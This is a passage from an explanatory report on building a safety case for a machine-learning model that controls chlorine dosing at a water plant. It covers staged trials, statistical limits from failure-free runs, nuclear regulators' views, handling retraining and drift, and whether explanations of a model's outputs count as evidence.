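| Advice with approval | In three months, operators catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors | Operators approve a dangerous proposal that nobody planted | The operator restores the conventional setpoint |
| Limited direct control | Six months with no dangerous proposals and no interlock trips caused by the model | One of either, or a failed return to the PID loop | The PLC switches to the PID loop with a seasonal setpoint |
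| Monitoring | Forecast errors stay within their usual range | Errors leave that range or the river changes markedly | The same PID loop, with the model back in shadow mode |

Operators and engineers can do the hazard analysis before anyone has trained a model. They take each signal and ask what would happen if it were missing, too low, too high or late. Lateness is easy to overlook. A setpoint delayed for an hour by a network fault may arrive after a storm has muddied the river, and the PLC may still accept it because it is within the permitted range. If each setpoint carries a time stamp, the PLC can ignore any that are more than five minutes old. The analysis can cover failures that have never happened, but it can't show how often they will happen or include a hazard nobody thought of.

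A data review shows which conditions the records cover and whether the model's reported accuracy is believable. A common check, described by NEI Magazine, is to set some data aside and compare the model's errors on it with those on its training data. This can mislead if engineers pick the test readings at random, because with readings every 15 minutes, the model will have trained on nearly identical readings from just before and after each test reading. Setting aside whole storms and one entire winter is a much harder test. CISA notes that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture and that preparing the data requires operators' expertise. For example, an operator might remember that the analyser was broken during the worst flood on record.

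Tests with a real PLC can reveal faults that don't appear in a simulation, such as a controller that takes three minutes to detect that the model's computer has frozen. CISA suggests virtual controllers to speed up testing when physical effects don't matter. These would be enough to check that the PLC rejects a setpoint of 0.5 mg/L, but not to check how the pump responds. Neither kind of test shows whether the setpoints the PLC accepts are good.

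Shadow mode tests the model on real river data, including missing readings and readings from dirty sensors. But it tests the model's forecasts much better than its decisions. If the plant runs at 1.0 mg/L while the model proposes 0.85, nobody sees what would have happened at 0.85. A model could forecast the residual accurately through a year of shadow mode without having learned the effect of the setpoint, a flaw found in early models in the cooling trials. Tests on samples of river water, dosed at the proposed level, can provide some of the missing evidence.

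Once operators start approving proposals, the model's advice affects the data it later receives. If it cuts the setpoint at noon and the outlet reading falls 40 minutes later, it may wrongly attribute the fall to a change in the river. This stage can also make the model look better than it is, because operators reject some of its worst proposals. The utility therefore has to judge the rejected proposals too, since the model will act on similar ones once approval is no longer required.

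Limited direct control shows how the model performs without that filter, but only in the conditions the trial includes. A trial on summer weekdays gives little evidence about winter nights. Monitoring eventually covers rarer conditions, but by then the town is drinking water treated under the model's control, so the other barriers still have to work during the first serious flood.

### How much does a run without failures prove?

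Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate, λ, per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). The highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance is only 5%:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t

| Run without a failure | Hours | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days, as in the first direct-control test at Yokkaichi | 840 | 1 in 280 hours |
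| 1 year | 8,760 | 1 in 2,920 hours |
| 4 years | 35,040 | 1 in 11,680 hours |
| 34 years | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |

A controller that failed every 280 hours on average would still have a 5% chance of getting through the 35-day test in the first row without a failure, so the test can't rule out that failure rate. The actual rate may be lower. The last row is the SIL 1 limit for continuous use. If the controller failed once during that test, the 3 in the formula would become 4.74, and the test would have to last 54 years.

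Ten plants running the same model could collect 300,000 hours in under three and a half years. But those hours can be combined only if the failure rate is the same at each plant, and ten rivers are unlikely to be similar enough for that. Retraining the model for each river produces ten different models, each with only 30,000 hours of evidence.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. If the chlorine model makes dangerous mistakes only in storms, its dry hours prove almost nothing, and the utility should count storms instead. After 12 storms without a failure, the highest plausible chance of failing in the next one is

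1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

A full year of operation, with more than 35,000 setpoints, may therefore not rule out a failure rate of one storm in five.

Independent protection greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. The table shows how long the plant would have to test the model to support its target of one failure in 1,000 years, assuming that testing reveals no dangerous proposals and that the barriers fail independently.

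| Protection around the model | Dangerous proposals the target allows | Clean test needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| Interlock that fails 1 time in 200 | 1 in 5 years | 15 years |
| Interlock and PLC limits that stop nine in ten | 2 a year | 18 months |

The year of shadow mode and the six months of limited control add up to those 18 months, provided that the model doesn't change between them. Hours when the river is below 5°C don't count, so the test would take longer than 18 months. Staff can count dangerous proposals in shadow mode without putting anyone at risk, because the PLC can still compare each proposal with its calculated minimum. The count misses any danger that the PLC's formula leaves out, such as the falling tank level before the redesign.

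The three nuclear regulators go further, stating that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. The 3/t formula doesn't contradict them, because it gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for one unchanging version of a model under test conditions, whereas a safety case needs a figure for conditions the plant hasn't met yet. The regulators also consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. They propose getting the required reliability from the surrounding design, with an independent and sufficiently reliable system to manage the consequences when the AI fails.

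Simulation can add thousands of storms, but it can't replace the real ones. If the model handles 10,000 simulated storms without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 10,000 for storms like those in the simulator. Let m be the share of real storms that the simulator gets wrong. In the worst case the model fails in all of these, so the limit for real storms is roughly

3/10,000 + m

If m is 5%, the answer is about 5%, and simulating ten times as many storms barely changes it. The utility can only estimate m by comparing the simulator with real storms, and it may have data on just a dozen. Simulation is much more useful for finding failures. One simulated storm that leads to a dangerous proposal is a good reason to stop, and engineers can search for such storms by trying combinations of conditions that the river has never produced.

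### What nuclear regulators ask for

In their 2024 paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC discuss four matters that an applicant should be ready to explain. The applicant should choose simple technology and protect the plant with several independent layers of defence, so that safety does not depend on any single layer. It should manage the AI throughout its life, from the choice of data to monitoring and retraining. Its documents should explain the basis for safety in a way that users, developers and regulators can all follow, including how the AI may fail and how that failure could spread.

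The paper also explains what to do when no standard fits, using the example of AI that helps reactor operators make decisions in a control room. The plant's owner would collect the nearest existing standards, such as those on control rooms and safety software, identify which parts can't apply to the AI, and find another way to manage the risk in each gap. A water utility could do the same with the 15 conditions for unattended plants, for instance by promising to repeat part of the six-month demonstration after each retraining.

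The NRC had the Southwest Research Institute check the agency's regulatory guides for such gaps. These guides are often more detailed than the regulations themselves. According to NEI Magazine, the institute found 71 guides with potential gaps and sorted them into eight categories.

| Category | What the guides leave unclear |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Whether AI may take a step that a guide assumes a person will take |
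| Special computations | How to evaluate a calculation that uses AI |
| Testing before and during start-up | Which extra tests an AI system needs |
| Habitability | Whether rules on control-room air and radiation should protect equipment if nobody works there |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Whether AI may carry out checks that guides assign to people |
| Software for safety-related uses | What to add to software guidance that is otherwise adequate |
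| Radiation safety support | Whether AI may do work that the guides reserve for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | What operators should learn if AI runs some of the controls |

Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting is the largest category. The number 71 overstates the conflict, because most of the NRC's requirements call for an action without specifying that a person must do it. Most also leave the method of calculation open. The exceptions include the rules for modeling a reactor's emergency cooling, which call for physics-based models.

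The institute thought writing new guides on issues common to many uses of AI might be more practical than amending dozens of old ones. It also wanted AI systems to detect inputs very different from the data used in development, and to stop abnormal outputs from spreading. In the example plant's assurance case, those two requirements would belong under claim 2.

### What had changed by 2026

Britain has since tried the process on specific uses of AI. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) led a seven-month "sandbox", in which regulators and companies discuss how to justify a new technology before anyone applies to use it. More than 20 people from ten organisations took part, according to ONR (2026). They examined two uses of machine learning to interpret images or video for tasks such as inspection and monitoring. In the project's funding proposal, ONR planned to outline a mock safety case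 for each use, focusing on claims and arguments. *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, by ONR and the Environment Agency, describes an earlier trial that included a mock case.

In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ONR reported finding no fundamental reason why the two proposed uses would be incompatible with existing British regulation. That regulation sets goals and leaves companies to show how they meet them, so it has fewer detailed rules that AI could conflict with. The finding is not an approval or a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application. Both uses also classify images, which is a very different task from changing a setpoint.

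The report's advice on early operation is the most useful part for a utility planning a staged trial. ONR accepts that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a while, and suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and initial operation, until the company understands the risks better. The example plant could therefore start with an operator always present and a higher minimum setpoint, and relax these measures as evidence accumulates.

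Agreement on how to justify AI has come more slowly. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* (2023) reported that the British regulators had pointed to the limited amount of established good practice. In 2026 ONR still cited a lack of consensus on assurance methods as an example of the uncertainty AI can bring, and it knew of only limited examples of AI in operation at nuclear sites. The safety consultancy Adelard has helped ONR with two research reports, including a route map for regulating and deploying machine learning.

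Both nuclear regulators are preparing new guidance, but it may not settle what evidence is required. ONR is revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases and expects to publish the final version in December 2026 (nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026)). The NRC will issue a new AI strategy within months, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, but its officials spoke mainly about how AI could save their own staff time. Neither regulator appears to have published a formal assessment of AI that controls nuclear equipment, although an unpublished one may exist.

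### When old evidence lapses

Test results apply only to the model version, equipment and river that were tested. If any of these changes, some of the evidence no longer applies.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| The utility retrains the model | Simulation, shadow mode and trial results | Tests of the PLC's limits and the interlock |
| The supplier updates the software that sends setpoints | Tests of the connection and the fallback | Data review, interlock tests |
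| Staff fit a different type of outlet analyser | Forecast accuracy, and the hazard analysis for that analyser | Tests of the PLC's limits |
| A wildfire changes the river | Data review, simulation, shadow mode | Tests of the PLC's limits and the interlock |
| The utility lets the model act at night | Trial results, and any claim about how quickly staff respond | Simulation, tests of the PLC's limits |

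Retraining affects the statistics most because it restarts the count of hours without a failure. If the plant retrained its model every month, each version would run for about 730 hours at most, which would support a limit of only one failure in 243 hours. The three nuclear regulators warn that retraining can introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to its latest data. They add that when a model adapts in service, earlier confirmation of its performance can quickly become obsolete.

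CISA advises owners to keep updating their models with new plant data. Dennis describes a range from a locked model to one that updates continuously, and wants any updates to follow a change-control and notification process agreed in advance. The example plant could keep one locked version in control while engineers train a candidate on new data. The candidate would run in shadow mode and could replace the old version once a year if it passed. Engineers could replay past storms through both versions to see where they disagree. They should compare the versions storm by storm, because the proposed setpoints can be almost the same on average and still differ by 0.2 mg/L in the worst flood.

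A supplier may update a cloud-based model without telling anyone. The utility can forbid this in the contract, and can also program the PLC to accept setpoints only from the version named in the assurance case. Staff should keep a copy of that version so they can restore it. Evidence from the supplier's other customers doesn't transfer easily. The nuclear regulators give the example of a camera system trained to spot fires in one building and then moved to a room with safety equipment. The software is the same, but the new room may have conditions that the training never included.

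The wildfire is the hardest change to manage because nobody plans it, so no change request triggers a review. The regulators use the term data drift when the model receives inputs unlike its training data, such as when ash enters the river. They use model drift when the relationship the model learned no longer holds. For example, new filters might remove more organic matter, so that equally muddy river water uses up less chlorine than before.

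Both usually show up as growing forecast errors, which staff can track with statistical process control, a method that CISA includes in its example of AI monitoring. Suppose the model's forecasts normally have errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 mg/L. A day has 96 forecasts, but neighbouring errors are similar, so they may carry only as much information as ten independent ones. The standard deviation of the daily average error is then

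0.03 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.0095 mg/L

An alarm set at three times this value, or about 0.03 mg/L, would rarely sound by chance. A lasting shift of 0.04 mg/L would usually set it off within a day or two. Staff would still need laboratory samples to tell whether the model or the analyser had drifted. The method also detects drift only in the conditions that occur, so a model that no longer works in floods can go undetected through a dry summer.

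### Does an explanation count as evidence?

Dennis argues that explainability helps establish trust in a system because it shows the system's reasoning to people who didn't design it. CISA considers such transparency critical for safety and regulatory compliance, but leaves open whether today's explanation tools are good enough for OT. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC are more pessimistic and don't think it is currently feasible to interpret clearly how an AI system's outputs relate to its inputs.

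Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, because an explanation added to an opaque model may misrepresent what the model does. That same year, the philosopher Alex John London responded to the general demand for explanations by pointing out that doctors use some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. On London's view, a utility should test the chlorine model thoroughly and worry less about explaining its outputs.

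The comparison with drugs is weaker for rare failures. A trial can enrol thousands of patients, but the example plant may see only a dozen storms a year, and the next one may be unlike all of them. Knowing how a model reaches its setpoints would help an engineer judge what it will do in a storm that no test included. Rudin's position is therefore stronger here, at least if a simple model saves nearly as much chlorine. An engineer can inspect every branch of a small decision tree, which gives direct evidence of how it will behave in untested conditions.

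An explanation of a neural network is less reliable evidence, but engineers can test it. If the explanation is that the model lowered the setpoint because the river was clear, they can enter readings for a muddy river, leave the other inputs unchanged, and see whether the setpoint rises. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong. They might find that the model lowers the setpoint every Monday because staff used to clean the analyser on Mondays and the readings rose afterwards. That would be a good reason to reject the model, but a sensible explanation is a much weaker reason to accept it, since the model may behave differently in the next storm.

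Explanations also matter more where no other barrier protects the plant from a model's mistakes. The claims about the PLC's limits and the interlock hold whether or not anyone understands the model. But no such limit protects the plant if the maintenance model is wrong to recommend calibrating the analyser only every three months. The reviewer should ask which service records led to that recommendation, and check the analyser against laboratory samples before agreeing to wait that long.
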